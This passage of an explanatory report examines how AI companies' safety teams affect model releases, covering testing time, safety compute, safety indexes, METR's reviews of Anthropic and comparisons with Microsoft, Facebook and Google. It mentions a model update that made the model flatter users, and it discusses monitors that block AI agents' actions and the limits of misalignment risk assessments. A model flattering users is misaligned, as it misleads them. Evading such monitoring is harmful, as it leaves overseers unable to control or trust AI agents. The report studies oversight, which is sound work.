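A remedy for one of these failures often wouldn't prevent another. Giving OpenAI's safety staff a veto wouldn't have stopped the flattery update, because no safety team had found anything to veto. Another month of the same tests wouldn't have helped either. It might have helped if a tester had turned a vague feeling into a specific question, such as whether the model would praise a terrible business plan, and then measured the answer. No company can write a test for every fault in advance, so it also needs to notice problems quickly after launch and be able to undo the release, which OpenAI did well in April 2025.

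Rushed testing is mainly a scheduling problem. A minimum testing period gives staff time but can become a formality, and some models need longer than others. Setting the launch date only after the results are in works better, but it is expensive for a company that has booked advertising and promised customers a product. The fallback plan for GPT‑4o was a cheaper compromise, but such a plan works only if the company has an older version good enough to sell.

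The board didn't know about the India test, so it couldn't have stopped the launch even with better tests or more time. The remedy is to make it impossible in practice to launch without the board's approval. For example, the company could set up its computers to keep a new model from the public until the board signs off. The unauthorised change to Grok's instructions in May 2025 was a similar failure, and xAI's promise to prevent employees from making changes without review was the right kind of response. OpenAI's misjudged alert in June 2026 was partly the same kind of failure. Staff on call saw the warning and dealt with it themselves, so a rule that sends certain alerts straight to a senior safety manager would have been more useful than another monitoring tool.

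Better evidence doesn't help much when executives already understand a warning and disagree with it. Remedies for that problem change who makes the decision or the consequences executives face for it, such as an independent veto, a duty to publish the reviewers' recommendation, or liability for the harm. Each could also prevent or discourage executives from overruling their safety staff when they are right to do so. A reviewer with a veto and no responsibility for the product has little reason to accept any risk. Publishing the disagreement is a milder option that leaves the decision with the executives but makes them explain it.

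Some cases fit more than one row. OpenAI's flattery update involved both a missing test and a small disagreement that the testers lost. Outsiders can also easily put a case in the wrong row, because a company would generally rather admit to a gap in its tests than to ignoring its staff. OpenAI's account of the update is more believable because it admits to some of both.

### How much the cases prove

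One well-documented case can disprove a general claim, as the India test does for the claim that every deployment of a powerful model went through Microsoft and OpenAI's joint board. But we can't tell from these cases how often launches go wrong, because people mostly hear about the failures, and a GPT‑4o test that took three weeks and went smoothly would not have been leaked.

Hindsight also makes a weak warning look strong. Suppose 5 of every 100 updates are bad, and testers feel uneasy about 4 of those 5. Suppose they also feel uneasy about 19 of the 95 good ones, perhaps because any change in a familiar model feels odd. A company that launched all 23 of these updates anyway would be right 19 times, or 83% of the time. After one of the 4 failures, though, people would point to the tester who had felt that something was off.

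OpenAI's decision to launch was still a mistake given the odds it faced at the time, though a smaller one than it looks now. Holding back all 23 updates for a week would give staff a chance to catch four failures, while delaying the other 19 unnecessarily. Those delays might cost hundreds of millions of dollars for a major new model, but a week's delay would have cost very little for a change in ChatGPT's tone that OpenAI hadn't planned to announce.

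The public record also leaves out some failures. Flattery, insults and fake nudes came to light within days because ordinary users could see them. If a rushed test missed a model's ability to help with a biological weapon, users wouldn't notice, and the company might not find out unless somebody tried it. The known cases are therefore mostly evidence about visible harms, but the tests that OpenAI compressed into a week in 2024 were for dangers that users are unlikely to notice.

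## Spending, testing time and outside ratings

We can learn little from individual launches about how much effort a company routinely puts into safety. Figures on computing power, staff and testing time could help, but AI companies publish few of them. Most of the other available figures come from anonymous employees. Outside groups also grade the companies, mainly on what the companies disclose.

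### Anthropic's 6%

In one sample week of July 2026, safety work took up roughly 6% of Anthropic's research computing, the company disclosed that September. The share was 12% for research that AI carried out itself, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

Anthropic called computing "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). An auditor can in principle check records of what each chip was doing. Anthropic is our only source for this first figure, though it wrote in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that outside evaluators would monitor such numbers in future.

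Anthropic considers its 6% figure for safety computing conservative, because it counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally. For example, training a model to follow its instructions more reliably makes it both more useful to customers and safer for the public, so the 6% may leave out all the computing used for that training.

The 6% also leaves out the computing that runs Claude for customers. If research took half of Anthropic's computing that week, safety research took 3% of the total. The classifiers that screen customers' requests are among the safeguards that matter most to a release, but both numbers probably exclude them. Anthropic also acknowledged that the figure is limited because some safety research depends more on skilled people than on chips, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

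Safety's share of computing in a single week can mislead because big training runs start and stop. Suppose safety work uses 6 units of computing and everything else uses 94. If the company pauses a run that uses 50 units, safety's share rises from 6% to 12%, though safety researchers have no more computing than before.

The safety share could also rise as AI takes over more of the research. If AI ran a quarter of Anthropic's research computing in July, the other three quarters must have had a safety share of about 4% to give 6% overall. If AI later ran half, and the safety share of each part stayed the same, the overall figure would rise to 8% without anyone deciding to give safety a higher priority.

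Companies would also have a reason to relabel their work if governments or rivals started relying on these figures. For this reason, Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would count doubtful cases as capabilities work. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job on their chips, and estimate that careful auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. That is accurate enough to detect a cut in capabilities research from 66% of a company's computing to 20%, as in their example. But if the error is 6% of all a company's computing, it could hide an entire safety share like Anthropic's.

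### The 20% that OpenAI promised

In July 2023 OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by that date, spread over the next four years. It closed the team ten months later. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

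The promise was smaller than it sounded, because OpenAI's computing power was growing quickly and the 20% applied only to what it already had. It was also unclear whether the team would get that amount every year or have to spread it over four years. The table assumes that OpenAI's total computing power doubled each year.

| Year after the promise | Share of that year's computing, if the team got the full amount every year | Share, if the amount had to last four years |
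|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 5% |
| Second | 10% | 2.5% |
| Third | 5% | 1.25% |
| Fourth | 2.5% | 0.6% |

On either reading, OpenAI could have kept its promise in full and still have been providing a smaller share of computing by the fourth year than Anthropic reported in 2026. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI promised one team a share of all its computing, while Anthropic reported the share of its research computing that went to all safety research. Anthropic's figure is better evidence in one respect, because it describes computing the company says it has already used.

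OpenAI's more recent 20% figure, the extra computing for its new monitoring system, is different again because it applies only to the work the system covers. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI won't pass the cost on to customers. If the system covered 30% of OpenAI's computing, it would add 6% to the total computing. OpenAI hasn't published how much the system covers.

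### How many people work on safety

In spring 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, asked nine companies roughly how many technical staff they had in each safety research team. Five answered its survey. Only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a number, reporting "10+" people working on product safety. OpenAI listed eight teams and projects without saying how many people were in each, and Anthropic mostly supplied links to its teams' web pages (*AI Safety Index*, 2026).

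Former employees have occasionally supplied missing figures. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of people at OpenAI working on the long-term safety of human-level AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. His count left out staff who worked on the safety of current products, so the company could truthfully have given a much higher number.

A company can easily change its safety headcount by moving people between teams or renaming the teams. Even an accurate count wouldn't distinguish a researcher studying the AI of 2030 from a tester who can delay next month's launch. But a count close to zero is informative, because a company can't do much safety testing without staff. The Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

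### From months of testing to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the testing, reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups only days to test leading models for danger, down from months in the past. One of the eight, who had worked on GPT‑4, said that testers had six months before that model's launch in 2023 and found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing. Some testers of o3, a reasoning model released a few days after the article, had less than a week.

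OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. This is a reasonable defence for tests that software can run, since a set of questions that once took two weeks may now take an afternoon. Automation doesn't help much with trials in which novices attempt a laboratory task, or when experts look for an ability that nobody has thought to write a test for. The GPT‑4 tester's account suggests that some dangers take weeks to find however fast the automated tests are. Short testing periods weren't entirely new in 2025, since OpenAI had run its main danger tests for GPT‑4o in about a week the year before.

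Testing time seems to have recovered somewhat since. At least two companies told the Institute in 2026 that the longest continuous access they had given an outside tester before a launch was between two and three weeks. OpenAI took 26 days to reach its final rating of GPT‑6 Astra after first finding evidence that the model might have Critical cyber capability. A finding that serious is unusual, so other models may get less time.

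The length of testers' access is also a poor guide to its quality. OpenAI said it had let some outside testers use a version of its model that it hadn't trained to refuse harmful requests, so they could see far better what the model can do. Google DeepMind switched off the relevant filters for its testers but didn't report giving them a version like this. Both companies have the final say over what they publish about outside testers' findings in the documents that accompany a model.

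In 2025 some of the Financial Times' sources also complained that OpenAI tested earlier versions of its models rather than the ones it released. A year later, Anthropic and Meta told the Institute that they released exactly the version that had gone through final safety tests. Google DeepMind said it had made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after testing, and hadn't mentioned them in the model's summary document. Minor changes are probably harmless most of the time, but outsiders have to trust the company's judgement of what is minor.

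OpenAI also told the Institute that outside testers finished testing only after its staff were widely using the model. OpenAI has since begun to require an alignment evaluation before broader internal use, at least for Astra, though that isn't the same as an outside test.

### Automated risk review at Meta

In May 2025 NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of privacy and social risks. Previously, product teams generally needed approval from human reviewers before launching a change to Facebook or Instagram. Under the new system, a team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision with a list of requirements. The team then confirms for itself that it has met them.

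Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new or complicated ones. The documents showed that it was also considering automating more sensitive reviews, including those on AI safety and risks to young people. In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation and said automated checks had taken over much of the routine work.

This change bears more directly on releases than a computing budget does, because it removes people who could hold up a launch. Automating 90% of reviews doesn't remove 90% of the protection, because most reviews concern small changes that a human would have approved anyway. The effect depends on how often the software mistakes a risky change for a routine one. A product team that wants to launch also has some reason to answer the questionnaire optimistically. Meta hasn't published the software's error rate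 or how many launches its human reviewers used to stop.

Automated review can also cover more work than any staff could read. Anthropic's monitoring software checked more than a billion decisions by its own AI agents in August 2026 and blocked more than 21,000, or about one in 47,000, Soni reported. A separate system reviewed the agents' work afterwards and sent about 50 urgent cases a week to human reviewers, according to Business Today. The number of blocked actions doesn't show how many dangerous ones got through.

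### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's latest index, published in July 2026, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Its staff collected public documents and survey answers up to 3 June. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six area grades.

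| Company | Overall grade | Score out of 4.3 | Risk assessment | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C− |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | F | D− |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D− | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The experts said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. The Institute also recommended that OpenAI stop letting its leaders override the Safety Advisory Group.

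The large gaps in the table are probably real. Anthropic publishes long reports on its models' dangers, while DeepSeek and Mistral have no safety framework. The small gaps mean much less, because the experts used their own weights and the Institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much they disagreed.

The grades also depend heavily on how much companies disclose. The Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell whether a company does little safety work or just discloses little of it, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. Google DeepMind told the Institute that its safety framework was fully implemented, while OpenAI described its own as still in progress. The difference may only reflect how strictly each company judged itself.

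A company could raise its grade for information sharing from D to B by publishing more documents, without changing any of its products. Its overall score would then rise by a third of a point, which is more than the gap between OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's scores.

Some indicators also reflect the Institute's own views. A company gets credit for answering the Institute's survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement it organised against developing superintelligence. Someone who thinks superintelligence can be built safely would object to a company scoring lower for sharing that view.

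None of the 37 indicators directly counts releases that a company delayed or blocked. Evidence collection ended before the Hugging Face break-in and before OpenAI held back GPT‑6.1 Astra, so neither event affected OpenAI's fall from C+ to C. xAI's low grade fits Grok's public failures partly because serious incidents are among the index's indicators.

### Scores for keeping promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) scored the public conduct of 16 companies against a detailed checklist based on eight promises that companies made in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was 53%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on that measure.

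A published checklist lets readers dispute individual scores, which they can't do with an expert's overall impression. But a zero for security means only that the researchers found no public evidence of it, and a company with excellent security might reasonably keep the details private so that thieves can't use them. The promises also included testing models before release but not holding back a model that failed, so a company could score 100% without delaying any release.

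SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, judged 12 safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling et al., *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 52%. The study measured only the quality of the written rules. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators in its own grades for frameworks, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than it looks.

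### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic gives METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, some unpublished material that the graders can't see, and lets it criticise the company's risk reports in public. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about the danger of AI speeding up AI research and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions.

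In its next risk report, in August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the danger from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that a classifier meant to block chemical and biological misuse had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months, according to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

METR reviewed the misalignment argument in October. Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low in July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside. METR also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher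 risk.

This is the most informative of the three kinds of outside assessment, because METR saw evidence that Anthropic would have preferred to keep private and used it to reach a less flattering view. It is still a judgement, and readers can't check the withheld examples.

METR's conclusion may not last, because by the same reasoning a more capable model could lose the "low" rating even if Anthropic's safety work stayed as good. A company with weak models and no safety team would also earn a "low". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that in November METR found Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He accepted that the company's heavy redactions made them harder to check, but said that publishing the details might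 help others speed up too.

### Does more effort change releases?

No published study seems to have tested whether companies that spend more on safety, test for longer or score better on a safety index also change more of their releases. They may not, because these measures reflect effort and disclosure, and a company can raise all three while releasing the same products on the same dates.

Safety spending can be valuable without changing any launch date, so an unchanged schedule doesn't prove that a company wasted the money. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) illustrates this with an economic model in which a developer can take extra computing for safety from either capabilities research or customers. Taking it from research delays new capabilities, while taking it from customers temporarily worsens their service but causes no delay. Under Gan's baseline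 assumptions, safety work that uses computing taken from customers cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. These numbers depend on how much protection a unit of safety research provides, which nobody has measured.

When Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, questioned Anthropic's record, Dario Amodei pointed mostly to decisions, such as delaying Mythos and aggressively filtering questions about biology, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin's complaints included how much computing Anthropic uses to speed up AI research. Both men could be right about the facts, since a company can make real sacrifices to restrict some products while using most of its research computing to make the next ones more powerful.

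A proper study would need a record of every model that a company seriously considered releasing, including those it never announced. For each model, researchers would need the launch plan, the dated safety findings and any other likely causes of a change to that plan. They would also need the reviewers' recommendations and a record of how much computing and staff time, and how many days of testing, went into the review.

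Even then, researchers would struggle to find enough models. Suppose companies hold back 10% of models after short reviews and 20% after long ones. By the usual statistical standards, a study would need about 200 models in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The leading developers together release perhaps a few dozen major models a year. Companies also tend to test longer when a model already worries them, which would make long reviews look more effective than they are.

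It would be more practical to compare the version of each model that the safety team received with the version released to the public. Companies already have most of the records needed. California requires a report only on models that a developer deploys, so any study based on those reports would miss the models that were blocked. Embedded assessors could collect the rest, if their agreements let them see launch plans and the reviewers' recommendations.

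## How safety functions fared at earlier technology firms

Long before chatbots went on sale, technology companies employed people to reduce the harm their products caused. Leaks, court cases and government inquiries have since revealed a good deal about how much influence those people had. Microsoft, Facebook and Google are useful to compare because each justified its safety work differently and gave its safety staff a different amount of power.

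### Microsoft stops work on Windows

In 2001 Code Red, a worm (a program that spreads itself between computers), infected more than 300,000 machines through a flaw in Microsoft's web server, eWeek reported. Customers were already losing patience. Route Fifty's *When software development produces a lemon, make lemonade* (2014) mentions a major flaw found in Windows XP only months after its release. So many people phoned for help in those years that Microsoft had to bus engineers to its support centre, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Shares Untold Story Behind Security Development Lifecycle*.

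On 15 January 2002, Microsoft's chairman, Bill Gates, told all employees in a memo that when they had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, "we need to choose security". The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed the whole memo. Gates gave commercial reasons, writing that great features "won't matter unless customers trust our software" and that some companies were slow to do business online because computers weren't reliable enough.

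This was an easy case to make. The customers being harmed had paid for the product and knew whom to blame, and Microsoft itself was paying for the phone calls and emergency fixes, so nobody had to rely on forecasts of harm. The Register still suspected a "PR smokescreen", because Microsoft had taken years to stop its email program from launching malicious attachments automatically.

In early February, Microsoft's whole Windows division stopped developing new features to look for security flaws. A similar halt had worked for .NET, a much smaller project, but people at first thought it ridiculous to try one with what one security director called a "9,000-person supertanker". *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security* (Fisher, 2002) reported that 8,500 engineers took part and that Microsoft spent over $100 million on security in six months, mostly on the halt. InternetNews' *Microsoft Spent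 $100M on Trustworthy Computing* says the halt lasted two months, while the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2002) described a one-month moratorium.

The next version of Windows for servers, Windows Server 2003, went on sale late, in April 2003. Microsoft had hoped to release it by the end of 2001, then in the first half of 2002, and it moved the date again after the halt, according to eWeek's *Security Initiative Delays .Net Server*. Microsoft partly blamed the security work, but the product was already late before Gates wrote his memo, and Directions on Microsoft thought other development problems might have contributed. The halt probably explains a month or two of the delay.

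### The Security Development Lifecycle

Microsoft couldn't stop work on Windows every time it wanted safer software, so it turned the emergency effort into a routine called the Security Development Lifecycle. Two of its designers, Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, describe the main steps:

1. When a project starts, a central security team assigns it an adviser, who stays with it until release.
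2. During design, the product team works out what attackers might want and how they could get it. It also turns off features that most customers don't need.
3. Engineers scan their code for errors and feed the program malformed data to see whether it breaks.
4. Once the software works, the team spends a period on security alone.
5. Two to six months before the software is finished, the central team carries out a Final Security Review.

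Reviewers independent of the product team told that team and top executives how well the software would stand up to attack, rather than simply passing or failing it. Formally, Microsoft's security team therefore had little more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has now, but it had strong support from Gates and the chief executive, Steve Ballmer, who had made the process compulsory. The process covered about 90% of the company's products, Michael Howard said in Naraine's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* (2005).

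Lipner and Howard write that the first of these reviews significantly changed the default settings of Windows Server 2003. They also thought that attacking nearly finished software was a poor way to make it secure, and that if the final test turned up many flaws, the right response was to find out why the earlier steps had missed them. Ethics workers at other companies later told interviewers much the same about reviews held just before launch.

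### Fewer security bulletins

Microsoft publishes a bulletin when it fixes a security problem, so it could compare its software before and after the change.

| Product | Before | After | Period | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows for servers, serious bulletins | 40 | 9 | First 320 days on sale | 78% |
| SQL Server 2000, bulletins | 13 | 3 | 15 months before and after an update | 77% |
| Exchange 2000, bulletins | 7 | 1 | 21 months before and after an update | 86% |
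| Windows for PCs (XP, then Vista), flaws | 129 | 66 | First year on sale | 49% |

The first three rows come from a post by a Microsoft security engineer, and the last comes from a Microsoft employee's count reported in Computerworld. Microsoft therefore supplied all the evidence, and it also decided when to issue bulletins and how many flaws to fix in each. SQL Server and Exchange had been on sale for some time before their updates, so outsiders may already have found the easiest flaws. The Windows comparisons don't have that problem, because they start from each product's launch. Naraine gave another count for the two server versions, 62 bulletins against 24, a smaller fall of 61%.

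Lipner and Howard called it premature to draw firm conclusions. But the numbers fell for several products built by different teams, and better security work is the most likely explanation. Howard (2008), in *Building Security into Windows Vista and the Microsoft Culture*, admitted that people argued about vulnerability counts but called them "the only concrete metric we have". He also told of a large financial company that asked Microsoft and a rival how they prevented security flaws, and bought only from Microsoft because the rival had nothing but excuses. Howard had an interest in telling this story, but it describes the kind of reward that Anthropic told investors to expect.

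The new habits spread slowly. A year after the memo, the Slammer worm attacked SQL Server, whose team had not yet learned the lessons of Code Red. Cherry (2003) wrote in *Slammer Worm* that customers worried each product group might need its own crisis to learn them.

### How Microsoft's security slipped

In 2014 Microsoft moved the team behind the programme into its cloud engineering division. Microsoft said the move would speed up decisions and that the team would keep its company-wide responsibility for the Security Development Lifecycle.

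In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. The key dated from 2016 and should have been retired. Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys by hand in 2021, after a large outage of its cloud service, and hadn't finished an automatic system. A US government panel, the Cyber Safety Review Board, called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" in its *Review of the Summer 2023 MEO Intrusion* (2024). The panel concluded that the company had "drifted away" from Gates's memo, and advised it to consider putting security work ahead of new features again.

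Microsoft had become good at preventing outages, which customers notice within minutes, but it gave less attention to the danger of an old key, which customers couldn't see. The State Department discovered the break-in only because it had paid extra for detailed logs and had written its own alarms to search them.

About a month after the panel's report, chief executive Satya Nadella told staff in a memo, *Prioritizing security above all else*, to "do security" if it conflicted with another priority. Gates had given nearly the same order 22 years earlier. Nadella's memo also tied part of senior leaders' pay to security goals.

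### Facebook's integrity teams

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, called its work against false, hateful and violent content "integrity". It expanded that work after Russia used the site to interfere in the 2016 US election. By 2020 it had 35,000 people working on safety and security, according to its head of integrity (Rosen 2021, *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day*). Facebook publicly justified the work as a way to protect elections and users' well-being. The teams often wanted to change the ranking system that chose what people saw.

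In 2018 Facebook changed its News Feed ranking system to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions". Mark Zuckerberg presented this as a sacrifice that would reduce the time people spent on the site. But Hagey and Horwitz, using internal documents, reported in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (2021) that staff had also been worried that users were commenting and posting less. Facebook measured success in points, giving 1 for a like, 5 for a simple reshare and 30 for a substantial comment.

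Before some adjustments for who was interacting with whom, a baby photo with 200 likes and 3 long comments earned 290 points, while a political insult with 20 likes and 30 long, angry comments earned 920. One Polish party told Facebook's researchers that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative because of the change.

Facebook's integrity staff proposed removing a boost for posts that the ranking system predicted would keep drawing comments and reshares as they spread. Early tests on political and health posts reduced false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. When Anna Stepanov, who led the work, asked Zuckerberg to extend the change, he was willing to test the idea. But by her account, the company wouldn't launch it "if there was a material tradeoff" with the interaction score.

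This was almost the reverse of Gates's rule at Microsoft that security should win when it conflicted with features, because an integrity proposal at Facebook could go ahead only if it reduced engagement only slightly. Frances Haugen, a former product manager on Facebook's civic misinformation team, said in testimony printed in the U.S. Senate's *Protecting Kids Online*, "The metrics make the decision." She added that Zuckerberg was still responsible, because he had built the company that way and controlled more than half the votes.

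Facebook replied that political divisions are older than social media. Lars Backstrom, an engineering vice president, said people will exploit any ranking system to some extent, which was why the company had an integrity team. Rosen pointed out that Facebook had begun phasing out the reshare boost for political and social posts in late 2019 and hadn't brought it back. Integrity staff therefore changed the product, though less than they had wanted. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

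One detail of Haugen's account is disputed. Good Morning America reported that she testified that Zuckerberg chose not to remove the boost in Myanmar, where people had used Facebook to incite violence. According to Hagey and Horwitz, Facebook was already making changes there, and Zuckerberg refused a wider rollout.

### Emergency measures and the end of civic integrity

For the 2020 US election, Facebook prepared temporary controls it called "break the glass" measures. It limited the spread of live videos that seemed to be about the election and lowered the confidence its software required to remove suspicious posts before human review. Integrity staff could evidently change the product quickly when executives saw an emergency and expected the changes to be temporary.

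Haugen argued that Facebook contributed to the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 by lifting these protections too soon after the vote. A spokesperson replied that the company had kept some of them on through that day and added more afterwards, Fortune (2021) reported. Rosen said that Facebook had turned some off gradually as warning signs faded, and called it "absurd" to blame the attack on how the company handled one part of its plan. He didn't list which measures were off by 6 January, so outsiders can't judge whether their absence mattered.

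In December 2020 Facebook broke up its civic integrity team, which had 300 members according to VICE News' *Facebook Whistleblower Says Company Chooses ‘Profits Over Safety’ All The Time*. Facebook denied disbanding the team and told VICE News that it had moved the work into a larger organisation to expand it. The whistleblower Frances Haugen called the decision a "betrayal" and told the Senate that it convinced her she needed outside help, according to Time. She gave internal documents to Congress and the press, and testified in October 2021.

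Integrity staff at Facebook seem to have won when the loss of engagement was small or temporary. Haugen went too far when she told senators that the company "consistently" resolved conflicts between safety and profit in favour of profit, because the election measures and the changes for political and health posts are exceptions.

She also thought the company misunderstood its interests. She told British lawmakers that people at Facebook saw safety as a "cost center", although the company's research found that users who had bad experiences were less likely to stay (Common Dreams, 2021). If so, integrity work would have helped the business, but the benefit would have taken longer to appear than a fall in comments.

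### Google's ethics reviews

Google published its AI principles in June 2018, after staff protested against its Pentagon contract. A central team then reviewed proposed products and deals against the principles and sent the hardest cases to senior executives. The justification was mostly moral, though Google also had a reputation to protect.

The reviews had some effect. In December 2018 Google said it wouldn't sell a general-purpose facial recognition service until it had worked through the policy questions. Reuters later reported that Google's cloud division had turned down a financial firm that wanted AI to help decide whom to lend to, because a review committee feared the system would repeat past discrimination. Google gave up possible sales in both cases, although neither was central to its business.

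Google was less tolerant of criticism aimed at technology it was counting on. In late 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, and her colleagues wrote a paper warning that large language models use a lot of energy, absorb prejudice from their training text, and write fluently enough to mislead people. Google asked her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees, saying that the paper ignored relevant research. Gebru set conditions for staying. Google said it was accepting her resignation, while she said it had fired her.

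More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest. Chief executive Sundar Pichai apologised that the episode had made some staff doubt their place at the company. In February 2021 Google fired Gebru's co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, accusing her of copying confidential files. These events must have made other researchers think harder before criticising a future product, though none of them was a release decision.

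### LaMDA and the launch of ChatGPT

Google had a capable chatbot well before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It described one called Meena in January 2020 and its successor, LaMDA, in May 2021. Two of the engineers behind them, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, wanted to let the public try the chatbots. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that executives had refused because the technology didn't meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. Both men left in 2021 and founded Character.AI. From August 2022 Google let some people try LaMDA, but only in a few narrow demonstrations.

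ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. Within weeks, according to the New York Times, Google's managers had declared a "code red" and planned a "green lane" to get products through ethics review faster. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and opened it to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March.

Bloomberg reported that one employee who tested Bard called it a "pathological liar". It also reported that Jen Gennai, who ran the review team, had overruled a risk assessment in which her staff said Bard wasn't ready. Gennai told the New York Times that she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added more risks to the document. Google released Bard as an experiment with limited access, so the review may still have restricted the launch.

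Google had commercial as well as safety reasons for holding LaMDA back. A chatbot that answers questions directly could reduce clicks on search advertisements, and it costs more to run than an ordinary search. After ChatGPT came out, Google had a commercial reason to release a chatbot quickly, and it released Bard in under four months. This suggests that the ethics reviewers had prevailed earlier partly because their caution fit Google's commercial interests. It doesn't prove that Google dropped its standards, because its chatbot had probably improved since 2021.

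### Cuts at Twitter and Microsoft

In 2021, a Twitter team that studied the ethics of the company's algorithms found that its tool for cropping photos slightly favoured white people over Black people and women over men, and Twitter largely stopped cropping photos automatically. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and laid off about half its staff the next month, including nearly all of that team, even though the team's work had improved the product.

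In March 2023 Platformer reported that Microsoft had closed its ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. The team had shrunk from about 30 people in 2020 to seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. An executive had told members that Microsoft's leaders were pressing to get OpenAI's models to customers very quickly. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the rules, and said it was investing more in responsible AI work overall. Unlike the security team's work, the ethics and society team's advice was not required before a product could ship.

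### Which conditions helped

| | Microsoft security | Facebook integrity | Google ethics reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main justification | Customers' trust | Elections and well-being | Published principles |
| Power | Compulsory review, with executives deciding | Proposals to executives | Could turn down some products, subject to executives |
| What shipped differently | More features off by default, fewer known flaws | Less boost for political and health posts | No general facial recognition, LaMDA only in demonstrations |
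| Who felt the harm | Paying customers | Users and the public more than advertisers | Mostly the public |
| Measure of success | Bulletins and flaws | Engagement, measured better than harm | No single count |
| What weakened it | Dangers customers couldn't see | Cost in engagement | A rival's launch |

Three famous companies are not enough to establish a general rule, but the differences between them suggest what made safety staff influential. Microsoft's programme lasted longest, and it had customers who complained, a metric to improve and a compulsory review.

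AI developers' customers will complain if an agent overspends or deletes their files, so we should expect work on reliable agents to last. The comparison with Microsoft fails for a model that helps a stranger make a weapon, because most of the victims wouldn't be customers. Computer worms harmed outsiders too, but they also harmed Microsoft's customers, whose complaints could help the other victims too. Even customers may not complain about a danger until after the damage, as with Microsoft's stolen key.

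### Why AI flaws are hard to count

AI has no equivalent of a security bulletin. A software flaw usually has a definite location and a fix that engineers can verify. Dishonesty in a model may appear in one conversation out of thousands, and retraining the model to remove it can change other behaviour. AI companies also choose their own tests.

Counting incidents works even less well for rare disasters. If safety work halved the annual chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%, the chance of getting through ten years without one would rise only from 82% to 90%. A clean record would therefore be very weak evidence that the work had helped, whereas Microsoft could see its improvement within 320 days.

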